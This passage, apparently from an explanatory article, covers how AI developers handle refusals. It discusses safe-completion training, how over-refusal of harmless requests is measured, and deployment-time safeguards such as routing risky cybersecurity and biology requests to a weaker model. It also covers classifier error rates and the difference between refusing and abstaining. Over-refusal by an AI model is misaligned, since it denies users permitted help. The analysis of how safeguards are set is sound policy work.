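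The biology prompts included harmless ones that look dangerous, to test for over-refusal. In the controlled comparison, the two models were equally safe across the whole set, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. It also made small gains on the harmless ChatGPT prompts. These results suggest that over-refusal fell, but average helpfulness scores don't show how many harmless requests either model refused. Jain and colleagues report the share of harmless requests refused, but for a small research model and questions chosen to be confusing. Neither result measures how often a current chatbot refuses harmless requests.

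Researchers disagree about how far to move away from refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the line between requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse, and aims only to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### One model with different safeguards

Safe-completion training still applies one policy to everyone, because the model has no information about users beyond the conversation. A security tester with permission to probe a company's network and an intruder without it can send identical requests. The developer can tell them apart, for example by checking the tester's employer, but only after training, when there are customers to check.

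Some developers now decide partly at deployment which requests a model will refuse. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its system card describes as "two configurations" of one model. Fable is available to the general public and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available only through "trusted access programs" and has safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to a company announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos at launch, according to tbreak.

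The previous version, Fable 5, was released in June with such a system. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of AI models to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that couldn't complete the riskiest ones. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, reports that Anthropic describes the safeguards as settings that it applies when the model runs, separate from the model's weights. The company can therefore lift some of them for one group of users without training another model.

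Different users need different safeguards partly because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 cybersecurity requests from the public are harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it will flag about 5 harmful ones and 20 harmless ones, so about four-fifths of the flagged requests are harmless. Among vetted professionals, perhaps only one request in 100,000 is harmful. The same classifier would flag about 2,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, and removing it for these users would reduce protection only slightly.

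When a request is flagged by mistake, passing it to a weaker model also does less harm than refusing it, because the user still gets some answer. Questions that a model has declined are usually passed on for the opposite reason, to find a model or a person more likely to know the answer.

Leaving the decision to deployment could also simplify training. A developer could reward a model for solving security problems, as marked by a checker, and decide later who may use the skill. But the skill remains in the model, so public safety depends on the classifiers and access controls. Honest people outside the trusted programs, such as independent researchers, also can't use it. The InstructGPT researchers wanted refusals to be adjustable for each application, but someone then has to decide who qualifies for which setting.

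### Refusing compared with not knowing

A model's decision to abstain should depend on its chance of being right, and its decision to refuse on the request and the user. As a model becomes more likely to be right, it has less reason to abstain but may have more reason to refuse dangerous requests, because correct answers to them do more harm than wrong ones. Passing risky requests to a weaker model can therefore work as a safeguard, though it would be a poor way to handle questions the stronger model can't answer correctly.

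A user who sees only "I can't answer that" can't tell whether the model lacks a reliable answer or is refusing the request. Users who mistake a refusal for ignorance may waste time rephrasing the question or adding details. When the model lacks an answer, they may assume it is withholding a reliable one. With a separate token for each reason, the system could tell the user why the model declined.

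Different people should also set the two thresholds. A wrong answer usually hurts the user who asked, so it makes sense to let users state their own penalty for errors in the prompt and thereby control how often the model guesses. They have little reason to lie about it. A dangerous answer often harms other people, and a user who intends that harm has reason to describe the request as harmless. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation before relaxing what the model refuses.
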